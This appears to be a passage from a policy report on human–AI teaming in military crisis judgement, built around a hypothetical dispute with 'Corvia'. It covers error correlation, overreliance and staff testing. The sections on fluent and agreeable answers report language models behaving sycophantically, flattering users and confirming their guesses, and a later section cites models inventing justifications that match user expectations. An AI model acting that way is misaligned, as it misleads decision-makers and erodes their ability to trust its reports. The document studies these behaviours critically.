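The tree is more accurate than either partner alone when their accuracy is similar. Once the machine is more than about 84.5 per cent accurate, the humans make the tree less accurate than the machine alone. Even with a perfect machine, the tree is wrong 9 per cent of the time, because both humans are wrong together that often and outvote the machine. A government might accept this loss of accuracy in exchange for human control, but it should know that it is making that trade.

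The tree also saves people's time. In the 75 per cent example, the first human and the machine disagree in 40 per cent of cases, so each decision needs 1.4 people on average. A three-person vote that stops when the first two agree needs about 2.4.

Berger and colleagues then applied the rule to six existing sets of human and machine answers, two of them on geopolitics. The first geopolitical set contained 52 questions from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, answered by a statistical model and by 111 people who had not seen any machine forecasts. The tree was right 10.4 percentage points more often than a vote of three people on these questions, and it needed 28 per cent fewer human answers. The second contained 422 ForecastBench questions, answered by 500 members of the public and an older Claude model, and the tree gained 4.5 points on these.

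In all six sets, however, the machine alone did better than the tree. The tree therefore always achieved augmentation but never complementarity, even where the machine was only slightly more accurate than the people. With accuracy that close, complementarity would have been likely if the machine and the people had made independent errors, but they did not.

### When people and machines make the same mistakes

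People can make the same errors as each other or as a machine, just as several language models can. The confirmation tree's designers measure this overlap with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree only as often as expected by chance given their accuracy, and 1 when they always agree. In the next table, humans are right 70 per cent of the time and the machine 75 per cent. In the cases with overlapping errors, kappa is 0.4, so two humans agree about 75 per cent of the time instead of 58 per cent.

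| Errors | Three humans voting | Confirmation tree | Machine alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 78.4% | 80.5% | 75% |
| Humans overlap with each other but not with the machine | 73.0% | 76.3% | 75% |
| Humans overlap with each other and with the machine | 73.0% | 74.4% | 75% |

When the errors of both humans and the machine all overlap, the tree is no longer more accurate than the machine alone, even though each of the three is as accurate as before. If the first human and the machine agree, they are wrong in about one case in five, compared with about one in eight when their errors are independent. The tree closes the case when these two agree, so the second human never sees it.

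A language model probably overlaps with people more than the statistical models of 2019 did, because it learned from what people wrote. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) compared GPT-5's errors with human errors on ForecastBench and found a correlation of 0.96, where 1 would mean that the errors always rise and fall together. That figure needs caution because the sample or the scoring must be unusual. The average squared error was 0.51 for people and 0.45 for GPT-5, but answering 50 per cent every time would give 0.25. On a set of social science experiments, the correlation was only 0.22.

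Byun and Wilder also asked GPT-5 to argue against the obvious view. This cut the correlation on ForecastBench to about 0.5, but the combined forecast's error fell only from 0.154 to 0.153. A machine that makes different mistakes is useful only if its forecast also contains information the humans lack.

The theory explains why a crisis staff is in an especially difficult position. If the staff know from experience how the machine's errors relate to their own, they can benefit from anything new in its forecast. If they don't know how good the machine is, they can be certain of improving only if its errors tend to run in the opposite direction to theirs, or if the machine is informative enough, and the staff uncertain enough, to outweigh the overlap in errors. The staff could build up the record they need to assess the machine's forecasts of tanker movements, but they have to guess how good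 it is at judging resolve.

Adding more models does little to improve accuracy because they tend to make similar errors. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 on 568 forecasting questions, compared with roughly 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. With a correlation of 0.77, averaging three equally skilled models reduces error about as much as averaging 1.2 independent ones, whereas three equally skilled people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1 independent people. A staff with one model would therefore usually gain more from another well-informed person than from two more models. The survey of forecasting agents mentions a simpler remedy: giving each participant a different part of the evidence so that they don't all follow the same lead.

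### A weaker forecaster can still help

A less accurate model can still improve the staff's forecasts if the two tend to make different errors. Suppose the staff's Brier score is 0.16 and the model's is 0.20, and neither leans consistently towards yes or no. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, a simple average of the two forecasts scores about 0.135, better than either alone. If the correlation is 0.9, the average scores about 0.17, worse than the staff alone. The average beats the staff's own forecast only when the correlation is below about 0.78.

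In *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) tested four language models, without access to search, on 4,974 questions that already had a forecast from a market, a crowd or a statistical method. After correction for calibration, the best model's Brier score was 25 per cent worse than that of the existing forecast. Yet a weighted combination of the existing forecast and the models' forecasts beat the existing forecast by 3.35 per cent.

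The method starts from the existing forecast, g, and moves it part of the way towards the model's forecast, f, giving g + w(f − g). The best weight, w, is positive if past outcomes usually fell on the model's side of the existing forecast, and close to zero if the disagreements between the two were mostly noise. The models' combined weight averaged 0.20 where few people had contributed to the market or crowd, and 0.03 where many had. A small staff working on a secret file looks more like the case with few contributors, although the study didn't include such a staff.

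The gain from combining the forecasts roughly halved when the models saw the existing forecast before giving their own. A staff that pastes its draft assessment into the prompt before asking for a probability will lose information in the same way. In a later test on 1,173 new questions, the gain was similar, but the uncertainty range included zero. Tiwari and colleagues also note that a better Brier score doesn't guarantee a better decision.

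### Choosing an arrangement for the staff

None of these studies tested senior strategists judging an adversary's resolve. The forecasters were mostly students, local volunteers and people recruited online, and the outcomes they predicted were known within months. Senior officers know far more about military affairs, which may help them recognise bad advice. They also have less time and more confidence, and subordinates may hesitate to contradict them. A command staff can take ideas from these studies about how to organise its work, but can't use them to predict how much its accuracy would improve.

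Using the machine as an adviser requires the least change, since the commander reads its assessment with the rest of the briefing. This arrangement is also the most demanding for the commander, who must decide each time whether to believe the assessment. It suits subjects on which the staff have seen enough outcomes to learn where the model tends to fail. Resolve is not such a subject, and people's tendency to defer to machines makes the arrangement even riskier.

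Averaging independent estimates removes that decision. The staff and the model must each produce a probability for the same dated question before either sees the other's, and somebody must keep the scores that set the weights. With equal weights, the staff's 44 per cent and the model's 71 per cent average to about 58 per cent; with a weight of 0.20 on the model, they average to about 49 per cent. Either average alone could mislead a minister, because both fall below the 62.5 per cent threshold in Fearon's bargaining example while the model's own estimate lies above it. The policy depends on which estimate is right, so the minister should hear about the disagreement as well as the average.

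A tiebreak needs a qualified second officer who has not heard the first one's view, which is difficult to arrange in a small staff whose members all attend the same morning meeting. The second officer should also not know which answer came from the machine, because a colonel who knows may side with the general against the evidence. The rule uses only yes-or-no answers, so it treats 51 per cent and 99 per cent alike. The staff can partly fix this by asking whether the probability is above the level that would change the policy, here 62.5 per cent, instead of above 50 per cent.

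They can also choose which mistake to risk more often. If the machine outputs "resolved" even when it rates resolve as fairly unlikely, the tree will miss fewer resolute adversaries but raise more false alarms. At the extreme, the machine always outputs "resolved", and only two humans who both judge "bluffing" can overrule it. If the humans are independent and each is right 70 per cent of the time, whether Corvia is resolved or bluffing, the staff would miss a resolved Corvia 9 per cent of the time and mistake a bluffing one for resolved 51 per cent of the time. A machine that always outputs "bluffing" would reverse the two figures. Which mistake is worse depends on whether the government fears an unnecessary war more than an unnecessary concession, and the government should make that choice, not whoever configures the software.

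Dividing the labour means that people and the model answer different parts of the question. The model could check whether the tankers really took the long route and find comparable disputes for a base rate. Officers who know Corvia could estimate how likely a bluffing president would be to accept the cost, and ordinary software could do the multiplication. The CIA's early experiments with Bayes' theorem divided the work similarly. The recent evidence is encouraging but limited. Only three experiments in the 2024 baseline used a division fixed in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 could easily have been due to chance. In the 2026 update, teams that divided the work did better on both standards, though other features of those experiments might be responsible.

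Dividing a question between officers and a model requires someone to decide beforehand who answers which part, and on what grounds. It also removes a safeguard, because nobody makes a second estimate of each part. If the model wrongly reports that the tankers took the long route, the officers' careful judgement about the president will make the final error larger.

For a question as important as Corvia's resolve, the officers and the model could divide the evidence work and still produce independent final estimates. If the estimates were far apart, a second officer would recheck the file before anyone averaged them. In the opening example, that officer might find that the model had counted the port official's report three times. Correcting this would bring the model's estimate down to the staff's, whereas an equal average would have kept half the error. The officer might instead find that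 the model had used a genuine report that the staff had overlooked, in which case the staff would revise their estimate.

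## Overreliance: causes, signs and remedies

Overreliance means accepting a machine's output when it is wrong. A second officer can find a report that has been counted three times, but only if someone asks for a recheck, and that may not happen if the general has already read "71 per cent" on a screen above a persuasive paragraph of reasons. A staff that guards only against overreliance can end up with worse judgements than before, because it can fall into underreliance, which means rejecting the output when it is right.

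### Counting both errors

Suppose a staff answers 100 yes-or-no questions with the help of a machine that gets 80 right. The staff accepts 12 of the machine's 20 errors and rejects 8 of its 80 correct answers. The staff then has 80 correct answers, 72 accepted from the machine and 8 from rejecting its errors, which is no better than the machine alone.

*From Text to Trust* (2025), a study of people making predictions with AI advice, defines overreliance as the share of the AI's wrong answers that people follow, and underreliance as the share of its right answers that they don't follow. Overreliance in the study was 60 per cent and underreliance was 10 per cent. The two rates cancel out because the AI was right four times as often as it was wrong.

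| How the staff behaves | Errors accepted (of 20) | Correct answers rejected (of 80) | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 20 | 0 | 80% |
| As in the example | 12 | 8 | 80% |
| Distrusts every answer more | 6 | 20 | 74% |
| Gets better at spotting errors | 6 | 8 | 86% |

Rejecting the AI's answer helps only if the AI is more likely to be wrong than right on that question, so ordering users to be sceptical may make them less accurate.

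These rates can overstate the machine's influence, because an officer might have reached the same wrong answer alone. To measure that influence, the staff should record each officer's answer before and after the officer sees the machine's, and count how often a right answer is changed to a wrong one. They also need many questions, because with only 20 machine errors to count, a measured rate of 60 per cent is compatible with a true rate from about 39 to 78 per cent.

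*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that the usual measures of overreliance don't fit language models' long, conversational answers. A page about Corvia may contain twenty claims, and the staff may question one and accept the rest. They can still pick out the claims that matter most and turn them into questions with definite answers, such as whether the tankers took the long route.

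### Experiments on military decisions

The largest experiment on automation bias in national security tested members of the public, not officers. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants played ten rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The adviser had either finished extensive testing and training or was still going through it.

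People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among people with a moderate background and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know almost nothing about AI tend to distrust it, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot come closer to the right amount of trust.

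However, changing an answer isn't a mistake in itself, since about half of the advice was correct. Better evidence comes from participants who had done badly during practice. As their background in AI increased, the share of their changes that led to the right answer rose from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent. Few participants had real expertise, though, and only 25 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

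In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets switched to the wrong answer an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time and the civilians 18.2 per cent. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the civilians switched at almost the same rate for both.

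Military education may explain the difference, but this comparison can't establish that. The civilians answered in 2022, before most people had used a language model, and the cadets in 2025. The cadets had also identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, while the civilians had identified 52 per cent, about what they would get by guessing. The estimates adjust for practice scores, but people who do little better than guess have good reason to take advice.

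Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, but that figure probably exaggerates underreliance. Each cadet played five easier rounds and had a four-in-nine chance of AI advice in each, which gives about 524 trials for the whole group, close to the 516 reported in the paper. The reported count therefore seems to include rounds in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. If so, a cadet who started with the right answer and kept it would be counted as rejecting good advice.

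Serving personnel may lean towards distrusting AI. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a military targeting system and tested it on Israeli personnel. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system, especially if many civilians might die. More detailed information removed the gap. The study found no automation bias, but it did not score approvals as right or wrong, so participants could have trusted both sources too much.

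*AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026) drew attention to the two experiments, which involved 2,015 people, and one reader asked whether the participants had behaved differently because researchers were watching. The reader contrasted the result with reports that Israeli operators in Gaza approved some targets from a system called Lavender in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think such early reports were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If so, an operator could follow the rules carefully and still pass on the machine's errors.

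People seem to defer to a machine most when they cannot check its answer. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues asked participants to recall whether a target they had glimpsed was an enemy. When a machine disagreed, participants reversed their answer in more than half of cases, although its advice was random. Judging an adversary's resolve is more like this task than like checking a visible object against a chart.

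Relying too much on automated systems and wrongly rejecting their output have both contributed to deaths. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries were involved in two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute these partly to errors in the automated system and partly to an established practice of relying on its automatic settings. In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under stress, rejected the identification. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, also use Army and Navy air defence as a case, and trace automation bias to the organisation and the system's design as well as the user.

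### Fluent and agreeable answers

A language model gives reasons for its answer, unlike an aircraft-recognition system that gives only one word, and readers can mistake well-written reasons for sound ones. Mark Steyvers and colleagues found in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025) that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answer even when the extra length did not improve accuracy.

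Language models also tend to agree with whoever is using them, which researchers call sycophancy. One cause is that developers train the models partly on people's ratings of their answers. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than other people did. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, even one conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict, and more convinced that they were right.

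Those experiments concerned disputes between individuals, but an international crisis is also a dispute, and the staff work for one of the parties. If they read in a model's answers that their government has behaved reasonably, they may find it harder to see why Corvia feels threatened. The size of the effect is uncertain. The 2025 version of the paper describes an 800-person experiment that compared a model instructed to treat the user's actions as justified with one instructed to treat them as unjustified, so some of the difference between the groups may come from the second model.

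Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested how agreement affects the search for an answer. They showed 557 people the numbers 2, 4 and 6 and asked for the rule behind them. In each of three rounds, participants gave a guess and their confidence in it, and a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 then supplied another sequence. The rule was that all the numbers were even. Many people guess something narrower, such as even numbers rising by two, and a chatbot that offers 8, 10 and 12 will seem to confirm that guess.

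| How the chatbot chose its examples | Found the rule |
|---|---|
| At random from sequences that fit the rule | 29.5% |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| With instructions to be agreeable | 11.8% |
| To confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% |
| With no special instructions | 5.9% |

The ordinary chatbot did about as badly as the one told to confirm guesses, and it also made people more confident. Batista and Griffiths show that this could happen to someone who reasons perfectly but doesn't know how the chatbot picks its examples. A chatbot that looks for examples to fit a guess will find some whether the guess is right or wrong, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the examples shouldn't change the person's confidence in the guess. Someone who thinks they are a fair sample will count each one as support.

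The staff could mistake historical cases they asked for as evidence about Corvia. Suppose they put the chance that Corvia is resolved at 44 per cent, suspect a bluff, and ask the model for similar governments that backed down. It finds three. If the staff treat each case as twice as likely under a bluff as under real resolve, their estimate falls to 9 per cent, although they have learned nothing about Corvia. RYAN's officers produced alarming reports in much the same way, because Moscow had told them what to look for.

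A larger experiment is more reassuring. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people a selection of 30 tasks, including forecasting the stock market, updating beliefs and dividing money. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with an AI. The AI was sycophantic, offering 63 per cent more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Yet among people who had leaned in opposite directions, those who used the AI ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who did not. The AI also made people slightly more accurate on questions with a correct answer.

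Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82 per cent predicted that the AI would drive people further apart. Users benefited from the conversations instead, most likely because they expected some flattery, allowed for it, and still learned from the facts and counterarguments. The benefit shrank when the AI was told to be more sycophantic.

The two studies are consistent if sycophancy does most harm when the model has little else to offer. In the number game, the ordinary chatbot could contribute only examples, and it gave unhelpful ones. In many of Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks, the model had useful information. A model has plenty of information about past blockades and shipping insurance, so its answers on those subjects may help a staff more than its flattery harms them. It has almost none about how much the Corvian president privately expects to lose, so a staff asking about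 that may mainly hear their own opinion repeated.

### Deadlines, deference and fading skill

In July 2025 the US Army War College ran a game for officers on a course for theater army staffs. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a team that could use Donovan, a Scale AI system running GPT-4o on a classified network. The organisers discouraged the team from using AI at first, but once they allowed it, the players immediately asked Donovan for a solution. Its plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources, and the players took thirty minutes to notice. Even then, one of them defended the plan by saying, "The machine said it was okay." The players nearly lost the game because of the delay.

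In an exercise that month for new Army strategists, students drafted a response to a Chinese cyber-attack and left out Taiwan, and Donovan did not mention it either. Wilcox and Metcalf take this as a sign that such systems cannot reason about matters without precedent. A simpler explanation is that nothing in the scenario or the students' papers prompted the model to mention Taiwan. The omission is still a warning, because a staff that uses a model to look for gaps may miss what the model misses. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and GPT-4o is now well behind the best models. Controlled experiments on whole staffs using language models in a crisis would be stronger evidence than either story.

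Showing officers an AI's estimate before they discuss their own can also prevent debate. Suppose five officers privately put Corvia's resolve at 20, 35, 45, 50 and 70 per cent. If they see the AI's estimate of 71 per cent before they speak, the officer at 20 has to disagree with both the AI and any colleague who has accepted its estimate. That officer may be wrong, but might also be the only person who knows that three of the reports came from one port official.

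Time pressure makes people rely more on advice, whether it comes from AI or humans. In the harder rounds of Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, which combined shorter viewing times with better-hidden aircraft, participants switched their answers more often, by about 3.5 percentage points after AI advice and 4 points after human advice. Some of that was sensible, because they could see less. In a crisis, though, the deadline also takes away time that someone might have used to read the original reports.

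People who use AI for months may lose the ability to do the work without it. The clearest evidence comes from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), studied 19 experienced doctors in Poland whose clinics had introduced AI that highlights growths in the bowel. Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients. Afterwards, when they worked without it, they found one in 22.4 per cent. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload might explain part of the fall.

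An analyst who reads only AI summaries could lose the sense of which attaché exaggerates or how a Corvian communiqué usually sounds. Nobody has measured this loss among intelligence staffs. It would be hard to detect, because few people would try to judge Corvia without the AI until the network failed.

### Signs a commander can see

A commander who has no record of how often the AI has been right can still check for overreliance by watching how the staff use it. The simplest test is to turn off the screen and ask an officer to explain the estimate. An officer who has thought about it can name the two or three reports that matter and say what would change the answer, while one who has mostly accepted it will repeat the AI's phrases or ask to look again.

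The commander can also ask when the staff last overruled the machine, and why. If the machine is right 80 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, there is about a 99 per cent chance that a staff that accepted its last 20 answers accepted at least one wrong one. Frequent overruling is no better if the reasons are vague, or if the staff overrule only the answers that cast doubt on current policy.

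Other signs appear in meetings. Estimates that varied widely one day all fall within a few points of the model's the next, though no new report has arrived. Officers spend no longer on hard questions than on easy ones. They also stop checking a port because the system has raised no alarm there. This is an error of omission caused by automation bias, which the aircraft experiments could not measure because participants always answered before they received advice.

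Rising confidence is weak evidence that a discussion with an AI went well. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people talked with versions of an AI that ranged from objective to very sycophantic. Their confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale, with no significant difference between versions. They also rated the objective version as less respectful. Staff complaints that a model is irritating may therefore be slight evidence in its favour.

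### What the remedies achieve and cost

Writing down an estimate before seeing the machine's is one of the best-supported remedies for overreliance. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested interfaces that made people answer first, wait for the advice, or request it. These interfaces reduced overreliance more than showing the advice with an explanation, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the ones that reduced it most.

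Writing down their own figures before consulting the model might take a staff of five ten minutes per question. The War College team began its work without AI and still seized on Donovan's plan, so thinking first may not be enough, and written figures are harder to forget. The officers should keep these figures out of the prompt, because a model that has the staff's view may agree with it.

The evidence that training reduces overreliance is promising but indirect. The cadets resisted bad advice better than the civilians, but the two groups differed in many ways besides training. In the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, a half-hour course that covered when to trust the models improved accuracy. But Horowitz and Kahn's curve suggests that a short introduction to AI could bring complete beginners to the level of knowledge at which people rely on it most. Wilcox and Metcalf recommend having planners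 break a model in training, so that they see it fail before they depend on it. In an afternoon, a staff could plant a false report about Corvia and watch the model build an assessment on it. They would have to repeat the exercise whenever the model changed, because its weaknesses would change too.

Explanations are the easiest remedy for software companies to supply, but the evidence for them is weak. *From Text to Trust* added a language model's analyses to an AI's predictions of people's incomes and of whether offenders would reoffend. The analyses did not significantly change accuracy, overreliance or underreliance. In the Israeli experiments, extra information made people more willing to act on the machine's advice, which helps only if the advice is good. Across earlier studies, human-AI teams that received explanations without feedback did worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever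 was better.

An explanation helps most when it lets the reader check something. With a list of the five reports behind an estimate and the original source of each, a reader would spot the port official in a few minutes. Three well-written paragraphs on Corvian strategic culture would take as long to read and wouldn't help the reader find the error.

A designated critic takes more time, perhaps half a day of one good officer's work for a major assessment. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent* (2001) that people who sincerely disagreed stimulated more original thinking in a group than people playing devil's advocate. The commander should therefore look first for an officer who already doubts the estimate, and assign the role only if nobody does. After the surprise attack of 1973, Israel set up an office to argue against accepted assessments, but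 it did not prevent the surprise attack of October 2023. A second language model can produce objections within a minute, but an officer still has to decide which ones deserve an answer.

Practice without the tool is the remedy that takes the most time, and the evidence for it comes from other professions. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a simulator with the automation off. The pilots still handled the aircraft reasonably well, but they had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation usually handled, such as keeping track of their position and recognising instrument failures. Pilots who stayed mentally engaged during automated flight had kept more of those mental skills.

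An intelligence staff could write one assessment a month without the AI system, then compare it with the system's. This could take a small team two days. It would keep the staff in practice and show whether they could manage if Corvia cut the network.

A staff with one hour before the minister's call can't do all of this. It could spend ten minutes making private estimates, twenty tracing the main reports to their sources, ten hearing from whoever disagrees most, and the last twenty writing the answer.

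### Rank and experience

Senior officers say they are wary of AI. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from whom the services choose generals and admirals. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." Each officer rated their trust in nine hypothetical military uses of AI, which varied in features such as precision, autonomy and expected casualties. On a scale from 0 to 1, trust averaged 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It averaged 0.68 when humans and the machine shared control and 0.59 when the machine acted alone. Trust varied little by rank.

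Lushenko presents the results as evidence about strategic decisions, but the officers rated technologies that the Army might use in a large war, such as strike and surveillance systems. They were also told how precise the technologies were, which nobody can specify for a system that judges resolve. The officers trusted the technologies more for collecting intelligence than for strikes. Officers who insist on approving every missile launch might therefore examine the assessment that prompted it less closely. A survey can't show whether they do, because it measures stated trust and not how people use advice. Experiments published by the Australian Army Research Centre also raise the possibility that personnel pay too little attention to decision aids for the aids to do much good or harm.

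Studies of behaviour suggest that experience reduces overreliance but does not eliminate it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read scans alongside ratings they believed came from an AI. When the rating was right, the least and most experienced groups were both correct about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 20 per cent for the least experienced and about 46 per cent for the most experienced.

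Experience can also make people dismiss good advice. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, participants who identified every practice aircraft correctly changed their answers after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right. Those with perfect scores had good reason to be confident, because they had done the same task minutes earlier and received immediate feedback. Generals rarely get such feedback when they judge a foreign government's resolve.

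An officer's experience should count most on the parts of the question where the officer has often found out the answer afterwards. If an admiral says that no navy could keep those ships at sea for 30 days without another tanker, that judgment probably deserves more weight than the model's. But neither the admiral's feeling that the adversary will back down nor the model's prediction about it deserves special weight.

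When a senior officer relies too heavily on a model, subordinates may also become less willing to object, an effect that experiments on individuals cannot measure. A colonel may catch a bad estimate that a captain has accepted, but if the general accepts it aloud at the start of a meeting, officers who might have objected now have to contradict their commander as well as the model. The general can avoid this by having everyone, including himself or herself, write down their own estimate, letting the most junior officer speak first, and asking for the model's estimate last.

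## Testing the tool and briefing its results

A general who hears the model's estimate last still has to decide how much weight to give it, and can judge that only from a record of the model's earlier estimates. Headquarters have tended to measure speed instead. Quinn, Sickler and Wiltse (2025), in *Modernizing Military Decision-Making*, describe how US European Command, where all three work, connected more than 150 live data sources and built software to replace decision charts that officers had updated by hand in PowerPoint. They estimate that automating reports could save hundreds of staff hours a week, but they give no figure for how well anyone at the command judges an adversary.

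This gap is older than language models. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) cites a review of decision software for battles that found few adequately validated models apart from physics-based ones.

### A trial before the crisis

A headquarters can run its own trial in quiet months, using questions whose answers nobody knows yet. One might be, "Will Corvia close any part of the strait to foreign fishing boats by 31 March?" Ten new questions a week is a realistic load for a small staff. The trial needs to compare officers without the tool, the tool by itself, and officers with the tool. The officers form two teams that swap roles every week, so that a difference in skill between the teams isn't mistaken for an effect of the tool. Those using the tool write down their own estimate before consulting it.

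A simple rule that always answers with the base rate is a useful addition to the test. If 10 of 100 feared events happen, a tool that answers "no" every time is right in 90 per cent of cases but misses all 10 events. The Brier score, familiar from the public tournaments, is a better test than the percentage of correct answers. Answering 10 per cent to all 100 questions would score 0.09, and a tool that doesn't score lower adds nothing to the base rate.

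To check calibration, the staff collect all the forecasts of about 70 per cent and count how many of the predicted events happened. With 20 such forecasts, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would expect 14 but could easily get anything from 10 to 18. The check means little with fewer than a hundred such forecasts.

The tool should also answer each question several times. The staff might write three versions of the prompt and run each five times. One version could ask whether Corvia will give way instead of whether it will hold out, since the two probabilities should add up to 100 per cent. If the 15 answers range from 55 to 80 per cent, wording and chance can move the estimate by 25 points. A narrow range is less informative, because a model can be consistently wrong. The 15 answers still count as one question when the staff work out how much evidence they have.

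### How many questions it takes

Suppose officers are right 70 per cent of the time alone and 75 per cent of the time with the tool. The number of questions each arm needs to detect the difference is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates of accuracy. The 7.85 reflects two conventions: a 5 per cent risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist, and an 80 per cent chance of finding one that does. Here the bracket comes to 0.3975 and the squared difference to 0.0025, so n is about 1,250.

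| Accuracy without the tool | Accuracy with it | Questions per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 75% | 1,250 |
| 70% | 80% | 290 |
| 70% | 85% | 120 |
| 70% | 90% | 60 |

Answering 1,250 questions at ten a week would take nearly two and a half years, and the developer would probably have replaced the model by then. The formula assumes that each arm answers different questions. If all the arms answer the same ones, the staff need fewer, because hard questions affect every arm. Suppose that on 10 per cent of the questions only the team with the tool is right, and on 5 per cent only the team without it is. The formula for shared questions then gives about 470, which is still most of a year's work. Even that may not be quite enough, because questions about one region are related, and a single event, such as Corvia calling off an exercise, may settle five of them at once.

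Major crises are far rarer. The International Crisis Behavior project, an academic database, lists roughly 500 international crises since the end of the First World War, or about five a year worldwide. At that rate, it would take 250 years to collect 1,250 crises.

A headquarters therefore can't show that a tool improves its judgement of resolve by five points. In about four months, however, it could find out whether the tool is 15 points better or worse than its own officers on ordinary questions. A tool that scored 15 points worse would be a poor choice for a crisis.

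Each update to the model weakens its record, because the earlier scores measure the old version. The staff can run both versions on the same questions for a few months and compare the results. With 150 questions, though, they could reliably detect only a change of about nine points or more, if the versions differed as often as the two teams above. They also have to know that an update has happened. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) orders agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify a system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. It also calls for the most advanced models to reach users "without delay". A headquarters that follows both instructions will know when its model changes, but will often be using a version with almost no record.

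Few command staffs have people to spare for this work. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco recommend that the CDAO fund data and evaluation support teams at the combatant commands. CSET's *Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage* adds that senior decision-makers should take part in testing the systems they will rely on. An admiral who has seen the tool give wrong answers in testing will probably find it easier to doubt its answers in a crisis.

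### Substitutes for real crises

The trial relies on small regional questions, and skill at answering them may not carry over to judging a president's tolerance of losses. The staff can look for signs of this problem by separating routine questions, such as those about port traffic, from questions that depend on a leader's choice. If the tool's advantage is smaller on the second kind, they should not expect it to hold in a crisis.

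Layton's worry that commanders will focus increasingly on what they can count applies to the trial too. In *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, Renic (2026) recalls that American officials in Vietnam relied on statistics such as body counts while underestimating the enemy's will and staying power.

Historical cases involve real resolve, but the model's training data may include their outcomes. Changing the names and dates helps only if the model can no longer identify the case, so the staff should ask it to name the crisis and discard any case it can identify. A model trained only on text written before the crisis would avoid this problem, but it wouldn't be the model the general uses. The best cases may be scares recorded only in the headquarters' own secret files. There won't be many of these, and the officers who choose the documents will already know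 which ones turned out to matter, so hindsight may affect their selection.

Experts can grade the reasoning without waiting for an outcome. They should see human and machine assessments in the same format, without knowing which is which. But good marks show only that the argument persuaded the experts, who may be making the same mistakes. The reasons a model gives may also differ from how it reached its answer. Probasco and colleagues cite research in which language models made up justifications that matched what users expected.

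Planting errors in test files lets graders count how many the tool finds. The staff could prepare 20 files on Corvia, each with one error, such as three reports that all rely on a single source or a denial mistranslated as a threat. A tool that finds 17 of the 20 is useful for checking evidence, but the score doesn't show that it understands Corvia's president.

### A briefing on Corvia

Probasco and colleagues retell Herodotus's story of King Croesus, who asked an oracle whether he should attack Persia. The oracle told him that if he did, he would destroy a great empire. Croesus attacked without asking which empire it meant, and the forecast proved correct when he destroyed his own.

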